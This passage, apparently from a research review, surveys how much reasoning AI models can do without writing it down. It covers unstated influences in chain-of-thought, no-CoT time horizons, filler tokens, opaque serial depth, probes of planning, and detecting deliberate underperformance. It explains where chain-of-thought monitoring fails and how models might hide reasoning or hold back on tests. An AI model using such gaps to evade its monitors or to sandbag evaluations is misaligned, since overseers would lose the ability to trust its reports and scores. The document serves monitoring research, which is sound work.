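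Models often wrote out calculations they could have done silently. Across all combinations of model and hint type, they followed a complex hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, even when they didn't need to write out their reasoning. This is encouraging for reading the text as a record of work, but training could change the habit. Models can also shape what their reasoning shows, so they may be less open in other situations than in a test where they have no reason to hide anything.

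### Influences that take little work

The argument from difficulty is better at ruling out omitted calculation than omitted motives. A problem may require pages of written reasoning even though a factor that changes the answer takes almost no computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose a patient. After writing out the conversion, the model may take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass and never mention it.

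They tested this by adding or removing one fact about a patient and comparing the results. If the model gives a particular diagnosis with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, the share of those diagnoses that the fact influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. R is then 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least 20 of every 100 correct diagnoses. If the reasoning acknowledges this influence in two of those 100, at least 18 omit it. The method can't identify which 18, and it assumes that knowing the patient's sex doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis in some unrelated way.

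The researchers then kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the diagnosis without written reasoning, so the text couldn't have been a justification for an answer the model had already reached. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, with almost no mention of either influence in the models' text. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, and the rates may differ for larger models.

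This is a counterexample to the claim that whenever a model needs a text to reach an answer, the text must disclose what matters. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because the step that required writing in METR's harder cases was decoding the clue. Bürger and colleagues expect disclosure to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive passes on the influence itself. METR makes a similar exception for simple behavior, such as letting a protected characteristic affect the assessment of a résumé.

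The omission has little effect on an estimate of computation, because one unstated consideration adds little to thousands of written tokens. The omission matters much more to someone who wants to know why the model chose its answer, since deciding to give a wrong answer on purpose may take no more computation than noticing the patient's sex.

### From dependence to total computation

Truncation and corruption tests measure how much an answer depends on the written reasoning, but not how much computation the model did without writing it out. Suppose two models have to add up the digits of the product 382 × 417. One writes "382 × 417 = 159,294" and answers 30. The other writes out every partial product before giving the same answer. If neither can answer without its text, both answers depend on the text completely. But the first model did the multiplication without writing out the steps, so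 counting its written steps would miss most of its computation.

Low dependence doesn't imply little computation either. Qwen3-4B ran a forward pass for each of the about 760 tokens it wrote after its answer last changed. Those passes count toward the total computation it used, but they may not count toward the computation needed to produce the answer. Neither estimate includes what the model worked out inside each pass, which researchers can measure more directly by making it answer without writing any reasoning first.

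## How much reasoning models do without writing it down

When a model answers correctly without writing any reasoning first, all the work behind the answer happened inside the network, either at that moment or during training. As long as the model isn't recalling the answers, the hardest questions it can answer this way give a minimum for how much unwritten reasoning it can do. The questions it gets wrong don't give a maximum, as with other tests based on success.

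Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, using 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way and 90.6% when given 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

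A percentage score depends on how hard the problems are, so Greenblatt converted the scores into human working time. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American high school competition. When the prompt stated each problem five times, the model solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. Its no-chain-of-thought time horizon, meaning the human working time of tasks it solves half the time without written reasoning, is therefore about 3.5 minutes. Among the problems in this range, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but it miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

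Greenblatt built a new collection of problems because the well-known ones were probably in the training data. Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on the well-known collections and did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as we would expect if it had memorized the answers. On the new collection, its scores fell smoothly as estimated difficulty rose. This is good evidence that it was not just recalling answers, though Greenblatt acknowledges that it may have memorized very similar problems.

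### Filler and repetition

Stating a problem several times adds no information, yet it raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Adding filler after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of dummy Latin text, had the same effect, and a string of dots helped nearly as much. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a second set of problems, which were computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

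| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times | Problem, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

The older models gained nothing from filler, in line with the 2023 finding that replacing a model's reasoning with dots didn't help it. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain. Filler doesn't help every newer model, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by more than 20 points. Repetition helped more reliably than filler did.

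A comment on Redwood Research's blog explains how meaningless filler text can help. At each filler token after the problem, the network can do more calculations based on the problem, then use the results when it produces the answer. If this is right, filler placed before the problem would not help, because the calculations at each token cannot use later tokens.

Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of calculations. Results can pass from earlier positions to later ones only as they move up through the layers, so every chain still has to fit within a single pass through those layers. To evaluate (38 × 47) − (62 × 19), a model could work out the two products at the same time at different positions, then subtract in a higher layer. With more deeply nested brackets, each step needs the result of the one inside it, so extra positions help less.

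Text with no relevant content can therefore contribute to an answer, though its contribution in these experiments was modest. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthened the time horizon of the models it helped by a factor of about 1.3, far less than written reasoning would. The effect may also be limited to arithmetic, which plays a large part in both sets of problems.

### Time and token horizons

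In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) extended Greenblatt's work on mathematics to 43 benchmarks, which also cover coding, general knowledge, software tool use and hidden message detection. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Prompts and restrictions on output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

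The researchers used two separate measures of each question's difficulty: the average time a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper, and the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. o3-mini tried each question eight times, and the researchers used the token count from its shortest successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

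To find a model's horizon, they fitted a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^a).

Here t is the human time or the token count, H is the horizon, and a sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals H, t/H is 1, so the chance of success is 50% whatever the value of a.

Suppose a model solves 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks, so its odds of success are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. The curve makes the logarithm of the odds a straight line against the logarithm of time, so the odds are even halfway between one and nine minutes on a logarithmic scale. This is three minutes, because three is three times one and nine is three times three. The fitted values are H = 3 and a = 1. This model would solve 80% of 45-second tasks and 20% of 12-minute tasks, so it would still solve some tasks longer than its horizon.

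GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes and a token horizon of about 1,500 tokens. The time horizon estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The trend across all 14 models is better established. The time horizon doubled every 373 days (interval 167 to 691) and the token horizon every 437 days (interval 341 to 571).

For comparison, earlier research found that on software tasks, the time horizon of models that could write out their reasoning doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

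Extending the trend gave a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with token horizons of about 3,700 and 12,000. Over two years, the horizon would grow about fourfold at the central estimate of the doubling time, twofold at the slow end of the interval and more than twentyfold at the fast end.

### GPT-6 Astra passes the forecast

The 2028 forecast was out of date within months. In September 2026, the same project ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of its benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

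The estimate is this loose because the tests had become too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. When a model solves nearly everything, the fitted curve is almost flat and reaches 50% only at task lengths far beyond most of those tested. Fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this unrealistic, since Astra still did badly on some tasks that take people only a few minutes. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, which cut the horizon to 18.7 minutes. Adding only three, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave 43 minutes, and leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave 9.2 minutes.

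A reader of the study objected that the imaginary failures have no support in the data. The researchers correctly replied that a curve fitted only to solved tasks isn't informative either, but this means the headline number depends largely on judgment. The length of tasks that Astra solves 80% of the time changes much less when the imaginary benchmarks are added, from about 1 minute to 1.5 minutes, because the real tests contain plenty of tasks of that length.

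The scores themselves are the more solid evidence of a jump. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37 | 70 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract patterns | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3 | 15 |

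Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median lead of 12 points. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Astra had a new prompt that told it to answer from immediate recall. But the new prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics, which it announced in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve problems without written working that were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before could manage only problems estimated at about 6 minutes. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, which roughly agrees with the newer one. These estimates may not apply to tasks other than mathematics.

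Astra's horizon varies widely between tasks. Among the 16 benchmarks that each gave a usable estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions, with a median of two to three minutes. The median understates Astra's ability because it leaves out all the tests that Astra nearly solved, but it shows that the overall estimate of 15 to 40 minutes may be far off for a particular task.

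### What the horizon measures

A question that takes people a long time doesn't always require much reasoning from a model. A chemist may spend half an hour deriving a fact that a model remembers from its training. Astra immediately answered 89% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the score doesn't show how many of those answers it worked out rather than remembered. Ward and colleagues accept that their benchmarks include some factual recall, but argue that enough of the questions depend on reasoning for the overall figure to be a good, though imperfect, guide.

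Besides recalling particular answers, a model can draw on planning stored during training. Astra's 78% on chess puzzles may come largely from such planning, as the skill of searchless chess networks does. The time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace without writing anything, but it doesn't separate work done while answering from work done during training.

The human times are also uncertain. The researchers had records of how long people took on some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times. If its estimates are consistently too high, every horizon will be too long. The growth rate is less sensitive to this problem, because a constant error would affect old and new models alike. Ward and colleagues found roughly the same doubling time when they used only questions with measured human times.

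Counting o3-mini's tokens avoids human times, so it is reassuring that the token horizon grew at a similar rate. But on a multiple-choice question, the shortest of several successful attempts may be a lucky guess, which would make the question look easier than it is. o3-mini may also write out many steps that a larger model doesn't need, so a token horizon of 1,500 doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 silently did the equivalent of 1,500 written tokens of reasoning.

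Other errors make the estimates too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer at once, so they may do badly simply because the situation is unfamiliar. A horizon measured without filler can also be well below what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In the tests of Astra, counting to 500 before the answer raised its score in competition mathematics from 77% to about 89.5%. Filler doesn't always help, though. Counting to just 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers.

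All of these figures describe how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. Ward and colleagues say they are not claiming that current models hide their reasoning, and note that some models write out reasoning they don't need. An observer who sees a short answer from GPT-5.5 can conclude only that up to a few minutes' worth of human reasoning might lie behind it.

The researchers suggest that three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complicated long-term plans, such as coordinating with other copies of itself. These judgments treat the model's unwritten reasoning as a shorter version of a person's, which is doubtful because the same model's horizon varies from seconds on some tasks to hours on others.

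### A limit from the architecture

A network's design puts an upper limit on how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a long enough chain of reasoning in a standard transformer has to pass through its written tokens, because a single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable step and the next.

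To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth is the number of operations on the longest path. A simple artificial neuron with four inputs has a depth of four. It takes one step to multiply all the inputs by their weights, two to add the four products in pairs, and one to apply a final function to the total. A layer with a million such neurons also has a depth of four, because none of them depends on another's output.

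Opaque serial depth therefore limits sequential work but is a poor measure of total work. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten sequential steps, because each round of pairwise additions halves how many numbers are left. A model can also do a lot of work by writing a long text, but no unreadable chain of steps is longer than a single pass allows. To continue a line of reasoning beyond that length, the model has to put the intermediate result into words, or into some code hidden in the words.

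Sheffield and colleagues, whose version of the measure Redwood Research published in September 2026, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17).

L is the number of layers, D is the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and T is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A made-up model with 100 layers, 8,192 values per token and a maximum text of about a million tokens has a depth of

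100 · (4 · 13 + 20 + 17) = 8,900.

Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 steps to the depth. Doubling the number of values per token adds 400, although it roughly quadruples the arithmetic in much of the network. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Large models can therefore be quite shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter model that uses only a small part of its network for each token. The same program gave 11,268 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

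Such figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit may exist. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, but nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real model, so researchers calculate the depth of a circuit they already have. The definition also has to limit the circuit's size. Otherwise the circuit could contain a table of the right output for every possible input, like Shannon's dictionary of chess moves, and even the most elaborate reasoning would count as shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the size grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, while Redwood Research's version sets a maximum of 10^26 operations.

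The result also depends on which steps count as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a Google model that drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it up to 48 times. If the drafts are readable, the model's depth is at most 23,571, about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, the chain runs through every draft, and the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of drafts. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so in practice this depth would be about a third of its maximum.

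Redwood Research's version counts ordinary tokens as readable as long as the model first learned them from human text or similar material, even if later training has made its reasoning unintelligible. This lets a developer calculate the depth from the model's design before training begins. But a low depth then guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens, and people may still be unable to follow it.

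Some designs have no such limit. If a model can store its internal states in memory, read them back later and continue, the unreadable chain can grow with every use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that neither the size of the network nor the length of the text bounds the depth of such a system. An observer who relies on a depth limit therefore needs to know about both the network and everything that carries information from one pass to the next.

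The minimum from behavior is measured in minutes of human thought and the maximum from architecture in elementary steps, so the two can't be combined into a range. Nobody knows how many elementary steps correspond to a minute of human thought, and the number surely differs between adding numbers and choosing a chess move. The architectural limit is more useful for comparing designs. If a new design multiplies the depth by ten, evidence that the developer's earlier models had to write out hard reasoning isn't enough to conclude that the new one must too.

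### Better pretraining or more depth

Unwritten reasoning could improve because networks get deeper or because they use their depth better. According to Redwood Research, open models have not become much deeper in recent years, and none that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. The depths of proprietary models are secret, but the researchers would be surprised if any were more than twice that. If this is right, depth can't account for most of the growth in time horizons, which doubled about once a year from 2019 to 2026.

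OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, links the ability to reason without writing to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The researchers measured the success of pretraining by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing. Some changes in architecture also helped.

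draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on the leading AI companies to publish the relationship for their own models. The link has a practical use, because a developer can measure perplexity before any of the later training and so get an early warning that a model will be able to do more without writing. It doesn't tell us what kind of ability has improved. A model that predicts text better has probably stored more facts and more ready-made solutions, and it may also have learned to do more calculation in each pass. Either would raise its score when it has to answer at once.

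Depth may have increased with Astra. draganover cites reports that it is a looped model, though OpenAI says it is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. The researchers who tested Astra saw clear gains on tasks that they regard as requiring sequential reasoning, such as tracing cause and effect or following a chain of lookups, as would be expected from a deeper model. But Astra gained only 6 points on sudoku, which also involves long chains of deduction.

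A perfect score on a sequential task may require less depth than it seems to. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, where each result gives the location of the next lookup. If all the links are in a table in the prompt, a person would follow them one at a time, in ten steps, but a network can work on every entry at once. In the first round, it finds where each entry leads after two links. In the second, it combines these results to find where each leads after four, and in the third, after eight. A fourth round adds the last two links. The network does much more total work than the person, but in four sequential rounds instead of ten steps.

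## Checking estimates against a system's internal workings

Astra's answers can't show whether it followed the ten lookups one at a time or combined them in four rounds. All behavioral estimates of planning have this problem, because different computations can produce the same moves and text. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, can look for the plan itself.

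Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as a later move, from the system's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, they change that activity and check whether the system's behavior changes to match. In the worked chess example, a probe might predict from a network's activity that White will capture the bishop two plies after the fork. If the network chooses the fork because of that capture, erasing the information about the capture should make the fork less likely.

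A successful probe is weak evidence of planning on its own. The probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and measure how much worse it does. The network may also contain a forecast that doesn't affect its choice. A failed probe doesn't rule out planning either, because the network may store its plan in a form that the probe can't decode.

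Interventions need controls as well. Almost any large disturbance will change a network's output, so researchers have to show that changing the supposed plan has a different effect from an equally large change elsewhere.

### A Sokoban agent that plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without an explicit model of the game or a search program. It also solves more puzzles when it has extra time to compute. This improvement suggests planning, but other mechanisms could also produce it. To test whether such an agent plans, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained one and examined its internal workings in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

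For each square of the grid, the network keeps 32 numbers in each of its three layers, and it updates them three times before every move. One set of probes used a square's 32 numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did. Another set predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the contents of the same square. A single square contains little information about the agent's route, so the network must have brought information from elsewhere into that square's numbers. Across the board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

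Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, and found that the decoded plan predicted its later moves better as the updates went on. In individual puzzles, the planned paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the agent replaced some paths that turned out to be blocked. These replacements suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, though these puzzles are selected examples.

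For the intervention, they built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle the long way, compared with how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size.

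| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe's pattern (%) | Agent's own route: random pattern (%) | Box's route: probe's pattern (%) | Box's route: random pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns, used as a control, diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one pattern to another. Compared with this control, the evidence that the agent uses its plan for the boxes is much stronger in the third layer than in the first. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well, which also suggests that it uses them. The behavioral sign of planning was right in this case, but confirming it required the internal evidence.

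### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with the engine's tree search turned off, so it picked each move in a single forward pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve them. A probe identified the square that the player's piece would reach on the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

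To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then reran the original position, replacing the activity at one square with the activity from the changed board. Doing this at the third-ply square, in one of the later layers, reduced the odds of the correct move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. At the most influential of the 61 other squares they compared, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

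They also found a route by which the information reaches the decision. In a transformer, attention weights control how much information passes from one position to another, and in Leela each position is a square of the board. One weight controls how much passes from the third-ply square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this weight to zero reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same component to zero had much less effect.

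Other components follow the way particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues blocked these components from passing on information about what a piece such as a rook could do from its third-ply square, the odds of the correct move fell by a similar amount in 60% of puzzles. This is good evidence that the network's choice of move depends partly on what a future move would achieve. But the puzzles were unusually tactical, the network had solved all of them, and the study followed only one line of play in each.

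*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh plies. The fifth-ply square had a strong effect on the first move in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. At the seventh ply, the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. Seven plies is therefore roughly the furthest look-ahead the researchers could detect, and is weak evidence of how far the network looks in a typical position.

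Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, using puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the third ply of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as we would expect if it compares the two lines.

Probes could detect the opponent's replies (the second and fourth plies), but when those replies went to squares not shared with other moves, changing the network's activity at those squares had no significant direct effect on its choice of move. The network may forecast the replies without using them, or use them in a way that the intervention misses. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned that a certain kind of sacrifice usually goes with a certain follow-up, and retrieve both moves together.

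### Plans that the network overrides

A plan may influence the network without deciding its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 of the puzzles in which Leela's network finds the winning move and then overrides it. The network's look-ahead still works in these puzzles. A probe could predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the weight that carries information back from that ply again lowered the odds of the right move. Another output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher after the right move than after the chosen one in 97% of cases.

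To test whether a learned preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful.

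In 45.6% of the overridden puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate. The internal evidence suggests that the network often found these lines and then chose another move, but an observer who saw only the missed checkmates would naturally conclude that it hadn't looked far enough ahead.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Language models can also prepare for words they haven't yet written. In a test published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the end of the first line, although the researchers had expected Claude to write poetry word by word, without much forethought. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the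 line as well as the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that this evidence came from a small number of examples and a proprietary model that outsiders can't examine. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, for example, they subtracted its average activity at the end of "-ing" lines from its average activity at the end of "-ight" lines, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme after steering about as often as they normally produced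 the correct one.

A model might still choose its rhyme early but not use it until the last word. To check, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rhyme had already influenced the earlier words in the second line. Steering had similar effects when models answered questions, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" rather than "a" before it.

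This planning is modest. The model chooses a rhyme word and writes toward it, but the experiments don't show it working out several complete lines and comparing them. The number of tokens before the rhyme also doesn't measure search depth. Choosing a word ten tokens ahead may require only one decision, whereas the third ply of a chess variation depends on the two before it.

### How far ahead written reasoning is planned

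A model could in principle have its whole solution ready before it starts to write. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller model they had trained on the test tasks. At each token of the reasoning, they used probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. The 12 kinds of task ranged from general knowledge to mathematics.

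In one task, two models had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. When one digit was left to check, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. The running count was already in the text and the last digit was in the question, so looking one step ahead would have been enough to determine the answer. Either the models didn't take that step or the probe couldn't detect it.

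For questions that depend mainly on knowledge, by contrast, the probe could often predict an answer from the first few tokens, but its predictions were right less often than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a vague "gist" of the answer, but it can still be useful. They had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within five tokens, which happened for 16.2% of commonsense questions and none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

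A probe that accurately predicts the length of a model's output can wrongly suggest that the model planned how much to write. The predictions were accurate for digit counting, but they could be made from the length of the question alone, because longer sequences take longer to count. They were poor in a task where the length of the reasoning depended on the path between two points in a network of links.

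The title of the February 2026 preprint said there was no global plan, but by the time the researchers presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they had changed it to a question, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026). Their conference summary says models have a short horizon "for precise future planning" and "generally encode limited foresight". The preprint's text had already limited the main claim to precise planning of the answer, so the title changed more than the findings did. The question suits the evidence better because a probe can miss a plan that exists. The main experiments also didn't alter the models' internal activity, so they can't show whether the signals the probes found influenced the reasoning.

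These short horizons are compatible with the rhyme results. A model can pick a rhyme immediately, but it has to count before it has the answer to a counting problem. If it counts in the written steps, the answer should become readable from its internal state only near the end, which is what happened. For tasks like this one, the finding supports treating the text as a record of the work. Tests that alter the text suggest the same for hard problems.

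### What internal evidence changes

The most direct correction is to estimates for systems that researchers call "search-free". Jenner and colleagues note that the searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues resembles Leela's in design and strength, and may therefore also have learned to look ahead internally. If it has, some of the planning that seems to have been stored during training actually happens during the game, within a single forward pass.

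Internal evidence could also show whether the language models that seemed to look only one ply ahead in four-in-a-row were considering the opponent's replies without writing them down. Researchers would probe for an internal representation of the reply, then change that representation and see whether the model chose a different move.

Internal studies are still a poor way to measure how much a system planned. They can detect a future move inside a network and show that it matters to the network's choice, but they don't count the positions considered or estimate a planning budget. The seven plies found in Leela were a faint trace in selected puzzles, and are therefore not comparable with the four to six plies estimated for people in four-in-a-row.

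Researchers also need to know what to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that the Sokoban agent would represent its plans square by square, and the chess studies relied on puzzles with a known best line. If a system represented its plans in a form that researchers hadn't thought to probe for, it would appear not to plan.

### Testing estimators on a logged search

An agent that keeps a record of its search would allow a more detailed test of behavioral estimates than a chess engine with a hidden search setting. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes a suitable agent, which can try out moves in a learned model of the game before each real move. It typically gets 19 imagined steps, and at each one it chooses a move and decides whether to continue from there or go back to the current position. It must go back when it reaches a depth limit.

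The log contains the depth of every imagined line, the number of different first moves and the number of visits to each position. In one Sokoban puzzle, the agent imagined four continuations and followed the third for its next five moves. After 50 million frames of training, the agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban puzzles with the imagined steps, compared with 56.7% for the same learning method without them.

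Researchers could give an estimator only the positions and the real moves, ask it for the search depth and breadth, and compare its answers with the log. Thinker is a good subject because it learns how to search instead of following a fixed procedure that the estimator might share. The test could also show whether an estimator confuses depth with total effort. With 19 steps, an agent could explore one line 19 moves deep, if the depth limit allowed it, or explore each of Sokoban's four directions four moves deep and have three steps left.

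The log would be an imperfect standard for checking estimates. Thinker's network could do some planning that never appears in the log, as the Sokoban agent's network does. It also receives learned suggestions and evaluations for the positions it imagines, which are a form of stored planning. And it can ignore what it imagined, so researchers would need to change some of the imagined results and check whether its real moves change too.

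Chung and colleagues built Thinker to improve play, not to test estimators. The studies behind the main behavioral estimates didn't use an agent like Thinker, so they don't show how large the errors would be for an agent whose search doesn't match the estimator's assumptions.

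## Detecting deliberate underperformance

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the system was doing its best. A strong system that holds back may do much more computation than its answers suggest, but whether an estimate of effort detects this depends on how the system lowers its score. Chess engines are a useful first example because programmers weaken them on purpose and publish their methods.

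### Weakened chess engines

Programmers can weaken a chess engine by cutting its search short. ChessBase's *Levels of skill* describes settings that fix the program's time or search depth for each move. Programmers can also let the engine search as usual but make it play a worse move than the one it found. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, lowering that engine's Skill Level makes it rank several moves and sometimes play a weaker one. Users can instead request a particular rating, which Stockfish converts to a Skill Level, according to a developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019).

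Lichess combines both methods in its computer opponents. The engine finds the four best moves, adds a random amount to each score and plays the move with the highest total. Suppose the four moves score 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6, and the random amounts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals are 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.5, so the engine plays the second-best move. Levels 1 to 5 all search to a depth of 5, yet their approximate ratings rise from under 400 to 1500, so an observer who inferred depth from playing strength would wrongly report five different depths. The weakened engine may even do extra work, because ranking several moves takes computation away from finding the best one, according to Stockfish's FAQ.

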